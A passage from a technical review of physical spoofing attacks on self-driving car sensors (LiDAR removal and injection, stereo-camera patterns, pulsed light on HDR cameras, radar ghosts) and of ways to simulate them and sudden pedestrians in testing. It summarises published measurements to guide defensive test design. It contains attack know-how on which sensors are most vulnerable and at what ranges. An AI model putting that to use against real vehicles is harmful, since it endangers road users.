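The same researchers ran separate closed-loop trials with a PIXKIT, a small automated vehicle controlled by the open-source driving system Autoware.ai 1.14.1. The vehicle carried the older VLP-32c lidar, and its detector grouped neighbouring points into objects geometrically. For the removal test, the researchers put an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV in the vehicle's path and limited the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage. Without spoofing, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of the dummy. Under attack, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it. In the injection test, at up to 15 km/h, the highest speed the test road allowed, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

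These trials show that the error can pass through tracking and planning and change what a vehicle does, which the 60 km/h runs leave open. They don't show that an automated car would hit somebody at 60 km/h. The high-speed runs used newer sensors and different detectors, with a human driving, and no trial combined high-speed spoofing with driving software in control. The researchers acknowledge this gap and attribute it to their test site, but they consider high-speed crashes very likely to be feasible.

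That inference is partly sound, because a detector that misses the pedestrian in every frame from 70 m to 30 m gives a tracker no detections over that distance, whatever the vehicle's speed. A slow trial is also harder for the attacker in one respect. With a half-second delay and the favourable braking value used earlier, a vehicle at 5 km/h can stop in about 0.8 m, so the attack has to keep working almost until contact.

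The main gap is that the closed-loop trials by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did not test a robotaxi's other defenses. A robotaxi would normally have cameras and radar that still detect the pedestrian, and it may have software that notices when a LiDAR starts to return random points. The researchers think fusion with other sensors could help but is far from sufficient, and they note that commercial operators may have their own countermeasures. They ran the trials only at night, and their equipment assumed a flat, straight road and a known sensor height. To claim more, a test team would need closed-loop runs at road speeds with the full set of sensors, probably with a soft dummy that the car can hit safely.

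### Stereo cameras and false distances

Stereo software matches the views of two cameras and calculates

distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift between images

Stripes or a chequerboard can make stereo camera software match the wrong points between its two images, because one stripe looks like the next. Suppose that the focal length times the spacing between the cameras is 84 pixel-metres, so an object at 12 m has a shift of 7 pixels. If the software measures 5 pixels, it puts the object at 16.8 m, and if it measures 9 pixels, it puts the object at 9.3 m. A matching error of a given size changes the calculated distance more when it makes the object appear farther away.

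*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of asymmetry, though the cause may be different. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the researchers could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or up to 12 m closer. They also tested two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, one model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and a second commercial camera. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the weakness appeared across the sensors, algorithms and models, and a small pattern in the right place was enough to exploit it.

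This attack leaves the obstacle in the object list but gives it the wrong distance, so a test that only counts detections would record a pass. The 20 m and 12 m errors are maxima, and a tester can't apply them at every range. For example, an object 10 m away can't appear 12 m closer. A usable test case has to state the true distance as well as the error.

In one driving test, the researchers projected a chequerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. They report that a half-second attack could trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The University of Florida says the team used a real vehicle at its controlled test facility, but the study's 40 km/h figure comes from the CARLA simulator. The attack's duration matters when setting a tracker's confirmation delay, because a tracker that simply waited longer than half a second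 before reacting would let a car at 50 km/h travel another 7 m towards a real obstacle.

Fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same error without an attacker, so the stereo attack is one of the cases a test team can sensibly run in both the natural and the spoofing sets.

### Pulsed light and cameras that merge exposures

Many cameras use temporal high dynamic range (HDR), which merges several exposures of different lengths, taken in quick succession, so that both a bright sky and a dark underpass are visible. This method assumes that the light stays steady during the sequence, and flashes that reach some exposures more than others violate that assumption. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) found in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that such flashes could make the final picture darker even though they add light, but the result depended heavily on the camera.

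The first test compared seven cameras, none of them automotive, at 2 m from the lamp in low light. Compared with continuous light, pulsed light reduced brightness by at least 80% in half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera. Four other cameras had no such frames in this comparison, and some became much brighter. One of the seven cameras did not use HDR, and 27% of its frames lost at least half their brightness, but only 1% lost at least 80%. The deepest darkening therefore seems connected with HDR, though strong flashing light can also disturb a camera without it.

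Daylight and distance weaken the effect. In simulation, it dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and in daytime scenes the change in brightness stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell by about four-fifths as the distance grew from 2 m to 8 m. These measurements do not support a test that blacks out a car's camera at 50 m on a sunny day. The attack does not apply to cameras that capture the whole brightness range in a single exposure.

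The vehicle test used a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the lamp 3 m in front of the camera. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames, and its contrast with the background fell by as much as 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on the empty road and a red one when an object blocked it, but it displayed neither under the pulsed light.

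The blank display may mean that OpenPilot missed the object, or that it declined to plan a path from a bad image, which could be the safer response. Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal state, and they say they have not established a failure of detection, fusion, planning or vehicle control. The car trial also can't separate the effect of the pulses from that of any bright lamp 3 m away, because the lamp was off in the comparison runs.

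### Automotive radar

The distance and relative speed in a false radar signal have to agree, so a false object whose distance shrinks from 60 m to 50 m in one second should also show a closing speed of about 10 m/s. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, demonstrated false measurements that met this condition, including a vehicle ahead that seemed to make an emergency stop. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes creating moving false objects at chosen angles on automotive-grade radars, and using noise to remove real objects.

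The strongest recent evidence on range comes from mmSpoof, a 2023 study. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, reports that mmSpoof spoofed commercial automotive radars in dynamic environments over a range of more than 100 m. A tester can't calculate a success rate from that maximum range, such as the share of frames in which a ghost should appear.

Earlier attackers usually had to know a radar's settings beforehand. *MadRadar*, a framework from Duke University, estimates them during the attack and can then add a false object, hide a real one or shift its apparent position. Motor1's *Researchers Find A Way to Use Radar to Make Cars Hallucinate* reports that this takes less than a quarter of a second and that the Duke engineers tested it on real radars in cars at road speeds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 m in a quarter of a second, so keeping a radar's settings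 secret offers little protection.

False radar objects, or ghosts, are harder to place accurately in direction than in distance. Xiao, Zhou and Yan, in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, report average errors of 0.45 m in distance and 2.67° in angle. The angular error amounts to 0.9 m sideways at 20 m and 2.3 m at 50 m, which could put a ghost in the next lane. These figures come from a simulator, and the errors may be larger on a real road.

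The best evidence of how spoofing affects a vehicle is older. *Who is in Control?* (2020) describes five attack scenarios in which false obstacles and false positions led an automated test vehicle, based on a Lincoln MKZ, to make dangerous driving decisions. The attackers stood at the roadside and knew the radar's type and settings. The *MadRadar* and mmSpoof results cover the radar's output, so a tester who wants to know whether a current vehicle would brake for a false obstacle of this kind still has to test that.

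### Measured bounds by sensor

| Sensor | Effect | Measured bounds | Test conditions | Whole vehicle tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR (VLP-16) | Removal | Up to 45° wide and 10 m from the device; 92.7% success at removing 90% of points | Cao and colleagues: success rate measured at 5 km/h | No, crashes in simulation only |
| LiDAR (nine models) | Injection of a chosen shape | More than 6,000 points on the VLP-16; not feasible on the other eight | Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues: measurements on the sensors | No |
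| LiDAR (Horizon) | Removal | Pedestrian missed in 96–100% of measurements from 70 m to 20 m | Sato, Suzuki and colleagues: 60 km/h, device up to 110 m away | No, human driver |
| LiDAR (AT128, with fingerprinting) | Removal | Missed in 87–100% from 70 m to 30 m; no measurable effect at 20–30 m | Same study and set-up | No, human driver |
| LiDAR (VLP-32c) | Injection | Average of 248 to 1,016 points, most at 20–30 m | Same study, 60 km/h | No, human driver |
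| LiDAR (VLP-32c) | Removal | Vehicle hit a dummy car | Same study, Autoware at up to 5 km/h, at night | Yes |
| LiDAR (VLP-32c) | Injection | Vehicle stopped for a false wall | Same study, Autoware at up to 15 km/h, at night | Yes |
| Stereo camera | False distance | Up to 20 m farther or 12 m closer on the ZED2; braking after 0.5 s | Bhupathiraju and colleagues: real driving test; 40 km/h in simulation only | Yes, for braking |
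| HDR camera | Darkening and glare | Cone at least 50% darker in 23% of frames | Domeke and colleagues: lamp 3 m in front of the camera | Parked car only |
| Radar | False distance and speed | Range of more than 100 m | mmSpoof: commercial radars in dynamic environments | No, radar only |
| Radar | Injection, removal and shifted position | Radar settings identified in under 0.25 s | *MadRadar*: real radars in cars at road speeds | No, radar only |
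| Radar | Injection and shifted position | Dangerous driving decisions in field tests | *Who is in Control?*: roadside attackers who knew the radar's settings | Yes |

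## How spoofing is put into a simulation

Testers recreate these spoofing effects in a simulator to find out how a complete driving system would respond at road speeds and in traffic. They can insert the false signal at several points between the sensor and the brakes, but the simulation does not test any part of the system that comes before the chosen point.

### One ghost car, inserted at four levels

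The test specification above includes a stationary ghost car 15 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. The cheapest way to create it is to add an entry to the object list: a car, 15 m ahead, speed zero, confidence 0.9. Tracking, prediction, planning and control then treat the entry like any other, and the tester sees whether the vehicle brakes. The detector has no influence on the result. A tester could swap in a detector that no spoofed signal can fool, and the vehicle would still brake, because the entry goes into the list after the detector has done its work. Such a run can't test perception, since it assumes that the attack has already fooled it. (If the entry goes in after the tracker, the run skips the confirmation delay as well.)

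To include the detector in the test, a tester adds false points to the LiDAR point cloud or edits the camera image, then checks whether the detector reports a car. The number of false points matters, and a realistic number depends on the sensor. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car 10 to 14 m away and counted 96 to 183 points on a 16-beam LiDAR and 517 to 965 on a 64-beam one. A fake car with 150 points at that distance would look normal in the 16-beam data but unusually sparse in the 64-beam data. This method still assumes that an attack could get the false points into the point cloud.

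A physical model of the sensor removes that assumption by simulating the real echo, the false pulse and the sensor's rules for choosing between them. A point of the ghost car appears only if the false pulse arrives while the sensor is accepting returns and the sensor selects it over the real echo. If the sensor randomises its timing, the ghost car's points scatter in the model much as they would on the road.

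The most realistic option short of a road trial is to feed simulated signals to a real sensor on a bench. For radar, an echo generator receives the sensor's own transmission and returns a delayed copy with a shifted frequency, which the radar detects as an object with a distance and a speed. When the ego vehicle brakes, the next echo must match its new speed. This method is harder to use with LiDAR, which measures in thousands of directions per scan.

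| Where the ghost enters | What the test exercises | What it skips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | Prediction, planning and braking, and tracking if the entry goes in before it | The sensor and the detector | Very low, with no need to render sensor data |
| Point cloud or image | The detector and everything after it, with fusion if the test includes the other sensors | Whether the sensor would record the false signal | Moderate, with sensor data for every frame |
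| Physical sensor model | The sensor's timing and signal selection, plus the software | Undocumented firmware, vibration, dirt | High, with heavy computing and sensor details that a manufacturer may not publish |
| Real sensor on a bench | The sensor's own electronics and firmware, plus the software | Sunlight, vehicle motion, the difficulty of following a moving car | Highest, with special equipment, runs in real time and one sensor model per set-up |

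These levels work best together. A team could add ten thousand ghost objects to the object list in overnight runs to find the positions and durations that cause hard braking, then repeat only those cases with false points or on a test bench.

### Errors in the object list and the brakes

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested how an automatic emergency brake and an adaptive cruise control respond to the errors that specially shaped objects near the road can cause in LiDAR perception. They introduced these errors at the object-list level, by altering the output of a LiDAR detector running in their simulator, and did not model the shaped objects. They altered the output in four ways: a real car vanished for a while, a false one appeared, a distance was off by a fixed percentage, or a detection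 flickered. The six scenarios were highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins, a parked vehicle partly blocking the lane, curves, and traffic with several vehicles. Each ran 120 times without errors as a baseline.

On the highway, hiding the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to a collision in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A false obstacle caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections flickered from frame to frame, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

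The explanation for the late braking is plausible, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. The emergency brake was supposed to act when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. In the baseline runs, that time never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet the brake acted in 6.1% of those runs. That could only happen if the controller and the evaluation calculated the time differently. The paper also reports that peak deceleration in baseline emergency braking was no more than 6.0 m/s², but that 4.8% of baseline cases exceeded 6.5 m/s².

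Ganiuly and colleagues don't name the simulator or give its frame rate. The frame rate matters because their main remedy is to brake only after an obstacle has appeared in three consecutive frames. This cut false emergency braking by 63.7%, but three frames take 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second and 0.1 seconds at thirty, so another team can't tell how much delay that reduction required. The study is useful for identifying kinds of failure, but much less useful for estimating how often they occur. It also can't show whether any roadside object would hide a car for 0.4 seconds.

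### False points in recorded scans

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR perception, inserts ghost vehicles into point clouds. It takes vehicles and their recorded LiDAR returns from Waymo's open dataset and places one 15 to 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle and up to 3 m to either side. It then traces each laser direction to find what the beam would hit, so that the ghost blocks the view behind it as a solid car would.

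In this benchmark, the ghost keeps the same distance and bearing from the ego vehicle for as long as the spoofing lasts. This is fine for testing a detector but poor for testing braking. A ghost car that stays exactly 15 m ahead has a closing speed of zero, so the time to collision is infinite and an emergency brake like the one above would not activate, even if the ghost completely fooled the detector. The stationary ghost in the specification, by contrast, closes at 13.9 m/s.

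*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) adds a false object to both a camera image and the matching point cloud, then gives both to a model that combines them. This is a fair test of the fusion software, which can no longer detect the false object by comparing the two sensors. It leaves out the attacker's hardest task, producing two matching false signals at once. The researchers edited the data because a full simulation would have required precise physical models of both the laser light and the electromagnetic interference with the camera.

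Hiding an object is even simpler to simulate, since the tester only has to move or delete points. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues recorded 3,115 simulated scenes with one, two or three LiDARs on the ego vehicle's roof. They altered only the central LiDAR's data, then replayed the data from all the LiDARs to the detector in Autoware. One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points one to three metres from their true positions. The other deleted every point in a sector up to 40° wide.

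Moving 400 points cut the share of vehicles detected to about 30% with one LiDAR, but the share stayed above 99% with two or three. Autoware merges the point clouds before detection, so the sensors that weren't attacked still captured the car's shape. The result holds only if the attacker reaches a single LiDAR, and the virtual sensor was a VLP-16, the older model that is easiest to attack. Lee and colleagues also strengthened the original point-moving attack by doubling the number of points from 200 to 400 and removing a 10° limit on the angle. They report both changes, so readers can judge how much stronger the simulated attacker is than the one in the original study.

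The pedestrian results show why the baseline detection rate matters. Even without an attack, the detector found fewer than 5% of the simulated pedestrians, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between its training data and the simulated figure. They define attack success as the share of previously detected objects that disappear. If a detector finds 40 of 1,000 pedestrians and the attack hides 20 of those, the success rate is 50%, even though the attack affected detection of only 2% of all the pedestrians. The researchers therefore avoid strong conclusions about pedestrians.

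### Checking a simulated mirror against a real one

None of these studies compared its simulated ghost with one produced physically. *Seeing is Deceiving*, the study of phantom objects caused by mirrors, did include physical trials as well as simulation, and it published enough numbers for others to compare the two.

It starts with geometry. A laser pulse that hits a mirror travels on to some other surface and returns by the same route. The sensor calculates the distance as if the path were straight, so it places a point behind the mirror at

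measured distance = LiDAR to mirror + mirror to object

If a mirror is 5 m from the LiDAR and a wall is 7 m from the mirror, the LiDAR reports part of a wall 12 m away, where the road may be empty. A mirror can also hide an obstacle by reflecting pulses towards the ground before they reach the obstacle, so that the LiDAR reports what looks like clear road.

The researchers measured both effects in a dry campus car park with a roof-mounted Ouster OS1-128 lidar, which scans ten times a second. For removal, they kept the car still and placed a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 m ahead. They did two ten-second runs at each of four mirror angles, and the cone disappeared at all four. For injection, they tested three mirror areas and three angles while a driver approached the mirrors from about 20 m away at 8 km/h. To isolate the ghost, they compared each scan with one taken from the same position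 without mirrors and kept the extra points.

From these points they fitted formulas for the ghost's distance, its sideways offset, the probability that it appears in a frame and the number of points. The formula for the last of these has the form

N = c × A^β × cos^γ(θ) × exp(−(d − d₀)² / 2σ²)

where A is the mirror's area, θ its tilt and d its distance from the LiDAR. The number of points peaks at the distance d₀ and falls off on both sides, and the researchers chose the constants c, β, γ, d₀ and σ to match the measurements.

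They then built the formulas into the CARLA simulator. At each step, the program uses the car's current position to calculate the probability that a ghost appears, then draws a random number to decide whether one does. If so, the program scatters N points around the predicted centre and adds them to the scan. Unlike *ATLAS*, it leaves the real points behind the ghost in place, so the result looks more like a cloud of dots than a solid surface. In the main run, the ego vehicle braked from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it.

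That crash depends as much on the following driver as on the mirror. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 7.5 m in this situation. A standard rule-based agent, rather than Autoware, drove the ego vehicle in CARLA, and the paper doesn't name the detector that turned the added points into an obstacle.

The last step was a test with a real car, a Kia Soul running Autoware with a LiDAR-based detector. With the smallest set of mirrors, the software detected an object but labelled it "unknown", with low confidence. It reported a car with 65% confidence for the medium set and 74% for the largest. The researchers then let Autoware drive at 8 km/h towards the largest set. It stopped for the nonexistent obstacle in every successful attack, sometimes well before the turn and sometimes abruptly, only a few metres from it. The paper doesn't give the number of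 unsuccessful attempts.

So how closely did the simulation match? One of the three CARLA configurations for which the paper lists results has a mirror of 0.18 m² at 30°, a size and angle that the researchers also tested outdoors. Putting its values into the published formulas gives the following comparison:

| Mirror of 0.18 m², tilted 30°, 4 m from the LiDAR | Value |
|---|---|
| Points in the simulated ghost | About 200 |
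| Points according to the published formula | About 140 |
| Most points measured outdoors at this size and angle | 25 |
| Distances at which the formula predicts a ghost | About 1.3 to 3.5 m |
| Predicted position of the ghost | 3.8 m from the sensor and 6.7 m to its side |

The simulated ghost had eight times as many points as the densest real one. According to the probability formula, it should almost never have appeared at 4 m. Its predicted position is impossible because the sideways offset is greater than the total distance. Misprints may explain part of this. The formulas make sense only if one uses degrees and another uses radians, and the formula for sideways offset has no finite value at 45°, one of the tested angles. The paper reports a close fit between formulas and measurements, but it compares them on the same trials used to set the formulas' constants.

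The emergency stop in this simulation therefore isn't evidence that a real mirror of that size would cause one. On the road, such a mirror produced only the low-confidence "unknown" object. The physical trials support the narrower claim that a ghost visible only to the LiDAR can stop an Autoware vehicle travelling at 8 km/h.

For a stricter check, the tester would set aside some of the outdoor runs before fitting the formulas, then test how well the formulas predict the ghost's position, its number of points and the frames in which it appears in those runs. The tester would also run the same detector on the real and simulated scans, since two clouds with equal numbers of points can lead to different detections. After that, the tester could have a real and a simulated car approach at the same speed and check whether they start braking in the same place.

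### Accidental faults and FADE

A cracked lens or a knocked sensor can also produce false data. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a tool that inserts such faults into the sensor data of Baidu's Apollo. It models 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults. Some represent damage, such as a broken lens or a lost laser beam, and others come from the surroundings, such as rain, glare or another car's LiDAR.

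Each model is a formula with adjustable parameters. For raindrops on the lens, FADE draws slanted streaks across the image and changes every pixel inside them:

new pixel = t × old pixel + (1 − t) × noise

where t is the transparency of the water. For a LiDAR that has tilted on its mount, FADE rotates the whole point cloud. A sideways rotation of 2° moves a car 20 m away by 0.7 m and a car 50 m away by 1.7 m, about half a lane.

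FADE searches for harmful parameter values by comparing drives with and without a fault. It first runs Apollo through a scenario without a fault and continues only if nothing goes wrong, because Apollo sometimes crashes even when its sensors work properly, as Pham and colleagues found. It then repeats the scenario with four random versions of the fault. A version scores well if the car comes closer to a collision than in the fault-free drive, or strays farther from its path. FADE combines and mutates the best versions and tests the new ones, stopping when the top four stay the same for three generations. A fault counts as harmful in a scenario only if more than five versions cause a violation, which guards against a single unlucky run.

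Tian and colleagues ran 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

| Fault | Average number of violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| LiDAR tilted | 95.0 |
| LiDAR with electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| LiDAR with signals from other LiDARs | 78.6 |
| LiDAR with lost beams | 60.8 |
| Camera lens broken | 34.2 |
| Camera overexposed | 28.1 |
| Raindrops on camera lens | 10.2 |
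| Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Mist on camera lens | 0.2 |

Tilting the LiDAR nearly always affected Apollo, but tilting the camera had little effect, evidently because Apollo relied on the LiDAR for position. A colour shift in the camera image affected how Apollo read traffic lights, not obstacles, and could make it take a green light for red or a yellow one for green.

The 95 violations in the table can be crashes, but they can also be cases of blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. The numbers also depend on how severe a fault the search could choose. A search that includes a 20° tilt will find violations that a search up to 1° would not, even if FADE explores any parameter range thoroughly, as Tian and colleagues reply.

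The researchers then tried to reproduce failures from the simulation with a small automated vehicle running Apollo 6.0. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or displaced the LiDAR by hand, and shone a strong lamp at the sensors. Cardboard boxes represented other road users. In five rounds of ten cases per fault, an average of 60% of the failures recurred with the covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with the tilted LiDAR, 80% with the displaced LiDAR and 92% with the lamp.

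This is better validation than most simulated attacks get, but the team started with cases that failed in simulation, so the check can reveal false alarms but not failures that the simulator missed. They also give no failure rate for the same drives without a fault, so some of the failures in the 60% might have happened with a clean lens.

FADE's results do not measure resistance to spoofing, because the faults it simulates are accidental. A patch of dirt covering a random 5% of the image will usually miss a small, distant pedestrian, whereas an attacker would aim to cover that pedestrian at the moment when it matters. Interference from other LiDARs usually appears as stray points, not as a car that slows down from one frame to the next. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, an accidental fault may have high intensity and continuity but has little precision. FADE narrows the gap somewhat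 by searching for the worst parameter values, but it searches only among the shapes that its fault models can take, so Apollo could pass every test and still brake for a well-formed fake obstacle.

### Does rain help the attacker?

Rain belongs to both fields, since it weakens real echoes and may also change what an attacker can do. Capraru and colleagues use this model for the strength of an echo from distance z:

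strength ∝ (reflectivity / z²) × exp(−2αz), with α = 0.01 × R^0.6

where R is the rainfall in millimetres an hour. At 30 mm an hour, an echo from 20 m away has about 5% of its strength in dry air. The factor of two is there because the light crosses the rain twice. A false pulse from the same distance crosses it once and keeps about 21%, so a simulator that dimmed both equally would make the attack too weak.

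The paper's simulated benchmark hardly supports its claim that rain lets an attacker succeed with fewer false points. The ghosts had at most 20 points, and by the looser of two criteria the detector already reported a car at every distance from 10 to 24 m in clear weather, so rain could not raise the success rate. The number of points needed stayed at 20 in all conditions up to 20 m. Beyond 20 m it sometimes fell to as few as two, but with the 16-beam sensor in heavy rain, success at those distances dropped from 100% to 20%.

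Each distance band had only five positions, so one position changes a result by 20 percentage points. For the 64-beam sensor at 10 to 14 m, the success rate under the stricter position test went from 40% in clear weather to 80%, 40% and 80% as the rain grew heavier, which looks like noise. The simulator also didn't model wet roads, where a film of water reflects laser light away from the sensor and removes the ground points that some defences rely on.

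The benchmark's evidence is clearer for real cars. At 20 to 24 m, the 16-beam LiDAR recorded 37 to 46 points from a real car in clear weather but no more than 19 in heavy rain, and the detection rate fell from 100% to 20%. Testers have good reason to include rain in removal and sudden-obstacle tests, but not yet to assume that rain makes ghosts easier to inject.

### What a simulated attack has to state

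Many of the doubts about these studies arise because a number is missing. The false wall that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues injected at 60 km/h is a useful example of what a specification needs, because their measurements provide some of the values but not others.

| What to state | Value for a simulated false wall | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor model | Velodyne VLP-32c, with a predictable firing sequence | Readers may apply the result to newer sensors that resist injection |
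| Number of altered points | Average of 248 at 50–60 m, 1,016 at 20–30 m and 410 in the last 10 m | A ghost with a constant number of points may be too solid close up |
| Position of the points | A fixed place on the road, with the spread in depth taken from recordings | A neat surface may fool a detector that the real, scattered points would not |
| Angle and range limits | About 10° wide at most, within 60 m | The ghost may be wider or farther away than any that researchers have produced |
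| Duration | Up to 3.6 s, the time a car at 60 km/h takes to cover 60 m | Nobody can compare the attack with a tracker's confirmation delay |
| Success per frame | Unknown, so separate runs at 95%, 80% and 60% | A ghost present in every frame makes tracking look weaker than it is |

Along with the per-frame figure, the tester should report whether the misses are scattered or consecutive, since ten scattered gaps and one gap of ten frames give the same percentage but affect a tracker very differently. For a removal test, the tester should report the same entries, but give the share of the object's points that disappear instead of the number of points added. Both kinds of test should also record the level at which the false signal enters the simulation, whether it replaces the real points behind it, and how the system performs in the same scene without an attack.

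If no one has measured how often the spoofed wall appears in a sensor's frames, testing a range of values is more useful than guessing one. For example, if the car brakes when the wall appears in 80% of frames but not when it appears in 60%, the tester can publish both results. Anyone who later measures the real share on that sensor will know which result applies.

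## How a sudden obstacle is simulated

A tester simulating a child who runs out from behind a van has to get the timing right, but doesn't have to assume anything about what an attacker can do to a sensor, as with a spoofed object. An error of one second makes the test either so easy that almost any car can stop or so hard that none can. The tester therefore has to control both when the child becomes visible and when the car would reach her.

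### What determines the reaction window

The tester chooses the object that hides the child, her starting point, her path and speed, and the path and speed of the ego vehicle. Geometry then determines the moment of exposure. Suppose the car's camera will pass the van at a sideways distance b. The child is a distance g beyond the van's front end and still a distance e behind the line of the van's side. By similar triangles, the camera can see her once it is within

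D = b × g / e

of the van's front end. Take b = 2.5 m and g = 0.5 m. If the child waits 1 m behind the line, the camera can't see her until it is 1.25 m from the front of the van. From 15 m away, it sees her only when she is within about 8 cm of the line. In practice, her own step into the road exposes her, and the reaction window is roughly the time she takes to walk from the van's side to the car's path.

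If the side of the car will pass 1.6 m from the van and the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, she reaches the car's path in about 1.1 seconds. That is less than the 1.37 seconds a car at 50 km/h needs to stop under the favourable assumptions used earlier. If the car passes a metre farther from the van, she takes about 1.7 seconds, which gives the car enough time to stop. If she runs at 3 m/s, she takes only 0.9 seconds even with the wider gap.

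These values are hard to change independently. A faster child shortens the window, but she also reaches the car's path sooner and may cross it before the car arrives.

Real pedestrians don't cross at a constant speed. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) simulate a pedestrian behind a stationary object who hesitates, accelerates suddenly as the car gets close, turns back, stops in the middle of the road, or rushes out when the car is already near. For each run, the simulator randomly draws values such as the pedestrian's starting position, target speed and acceleration.

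### Timetables and triggers

The simplest script has the child set off at a fixed time on the simulator's clock. Suppose her crossing point is 70 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which reaches it after 5 seconds. The script has her enter the car's path at that moment and, moving at 2 m/s, leave it about 1.1 seconds later. A car travelling at 36 km/h arrives after 7 seconds, so it would pass behind her even with its cameras switched off.

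A trigger prevents this by making the child start moving when the ego vehicle reaches a certain point. If she steps out when the car is 21 m away, a car at 50 km/h has 1.5 seconds before reaching her, and a car at 36 km/h has 2.1 seconds. A trigger based on predicted arrival time would give both cars 1.5 seconds. The slower car would still have an advantage, as it would on a real road, because it needs only about 1.1 seconds to stop.

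Chen and colleagues use a trigger distance. One planner they tested, which slows to a fixed low speed near any object that could hide someone, collided in 10.8% of runs when the pedestrian stopped in the road and in 86.7% when she rushed out. Their own planner starts with an assumed 80% probability that somebody is behind the object. It avoided every pedestrian who rushed out, but hit all of them when that probability was set to zero. However, all five behaviours involve a pedestrian, so assuming one is there is always correct in this test.

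Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measured how much the choice between a timetable and a trigger matters. OnCue is a framework that inserts hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In 247 of its tests, a pedestrian or cyclist waits out of sight before setting off. The researchers ran these tests both ways with five planners, three of them based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following other traffic. Adding up their published rates gives these totals:

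| Planner | Collisions with a timetable | Collisions with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, basic | 104 of 247 | 106 of 247 |
| IDM, slow (30% of the usual target speed) | 2 of 247 | 24 of 247 |
| IDM that imagines hidden road users | 23 of 247 | 27 of 247 |
| PDM-Closed (scores candidate paths by rules) | 97 of 247 | 133 of 247 |
| LatentDriver (learned from driving data) | 163 of 247 | 167 of 247 |

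The slow planner looks almost perfect with a timetable but only good with a trigger. It reacts to visible traffic much as the basic planner does, so most of its safety here comes from low speed and late arrival. Some of its 24 collisions may also be harmless, because the count includes contact at any speed and a scripted pedestrian can walk into a stopped car. PDM-Closed has 36 more collisions with a trigger than with a timetable, so the choice of script can also change the result of a planner that isn't deliberately slow.

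Triggers also have problems. If a car stops before it reaches the trigger point, the child never sets off, and the tester has to decide how to score the run. Ma and colleagues count it as an attempt but never as a success. Other traffic also keeps its original schedule, so a pedestrian who sets off two seconds later may walk into a recorded car that was nowhere near her in the original scene. OnCue marks such a scene as invalid, and the run again counts as an attempt but not a success.

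OnCue uses triggers only for road users who start from a standstill. The other 397 of its 644 tests use timetables, because a road user who is already moving, such as a cyclist, can't wait for the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle could avoid a timetabled obstacle by arriving late, so Ma and colleagues don't count a run as a success if the vehicle is more than 0.2 seconds behind schedule when the obstacle comes into view.

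### Working backward from the collision

OnCue defines the whole encounter relative to a reference car, so every planner faces the same requested encounter. The reference car follows the recorded route, obeys traffic rules and reacts to recorded traffic, but ignores the inserted road user (the target). "Behind schedule" means behind this car. Exposure is the first of three consecutive frames, 0.1 seconds apart, in which the reference car has a clear line of sight to the target within 80 m. Contact is when the target and the reference car first touch.

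Suppose the reference car reaches a chosen contact point after 6 seconds and the tester asks for a 2-second window, so the cyclist must come into view at 4 seconds. OnCue calculates what the reference car can see at that moment and finds the first visible point on the cyclist's route. If that point is 8 m from the contact point, the cyclist must average 4 m/s between the two. OnCue then extends the route backward into the hidden area to find where the cyclist must have been when the recording began, and keeps only starting points from which the approach stays out of sight. A learned model proposes 64 versions of the detailed motion. OnCue checks whether the cyclist in each version appears at 4 seconds, reaches the contact point at 6 seconds, and stays within limits on speed and acceleration.

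Checking the window alone isn't enough. If exposure and contact both happen a second late, the window is still 2 seconds, but the rest of the traffic has moved on and the van that was supposed to hide the cyclist may have driven away. OnCue therefore counts a test as on time only if both events fall within 0.2 seconds of their requested times:

| Hidden road user | Requests | Requests with a workable hidden start | Valid tests, as a share of those | On time, as a share of valid tests |
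|---|---|---|---|---|
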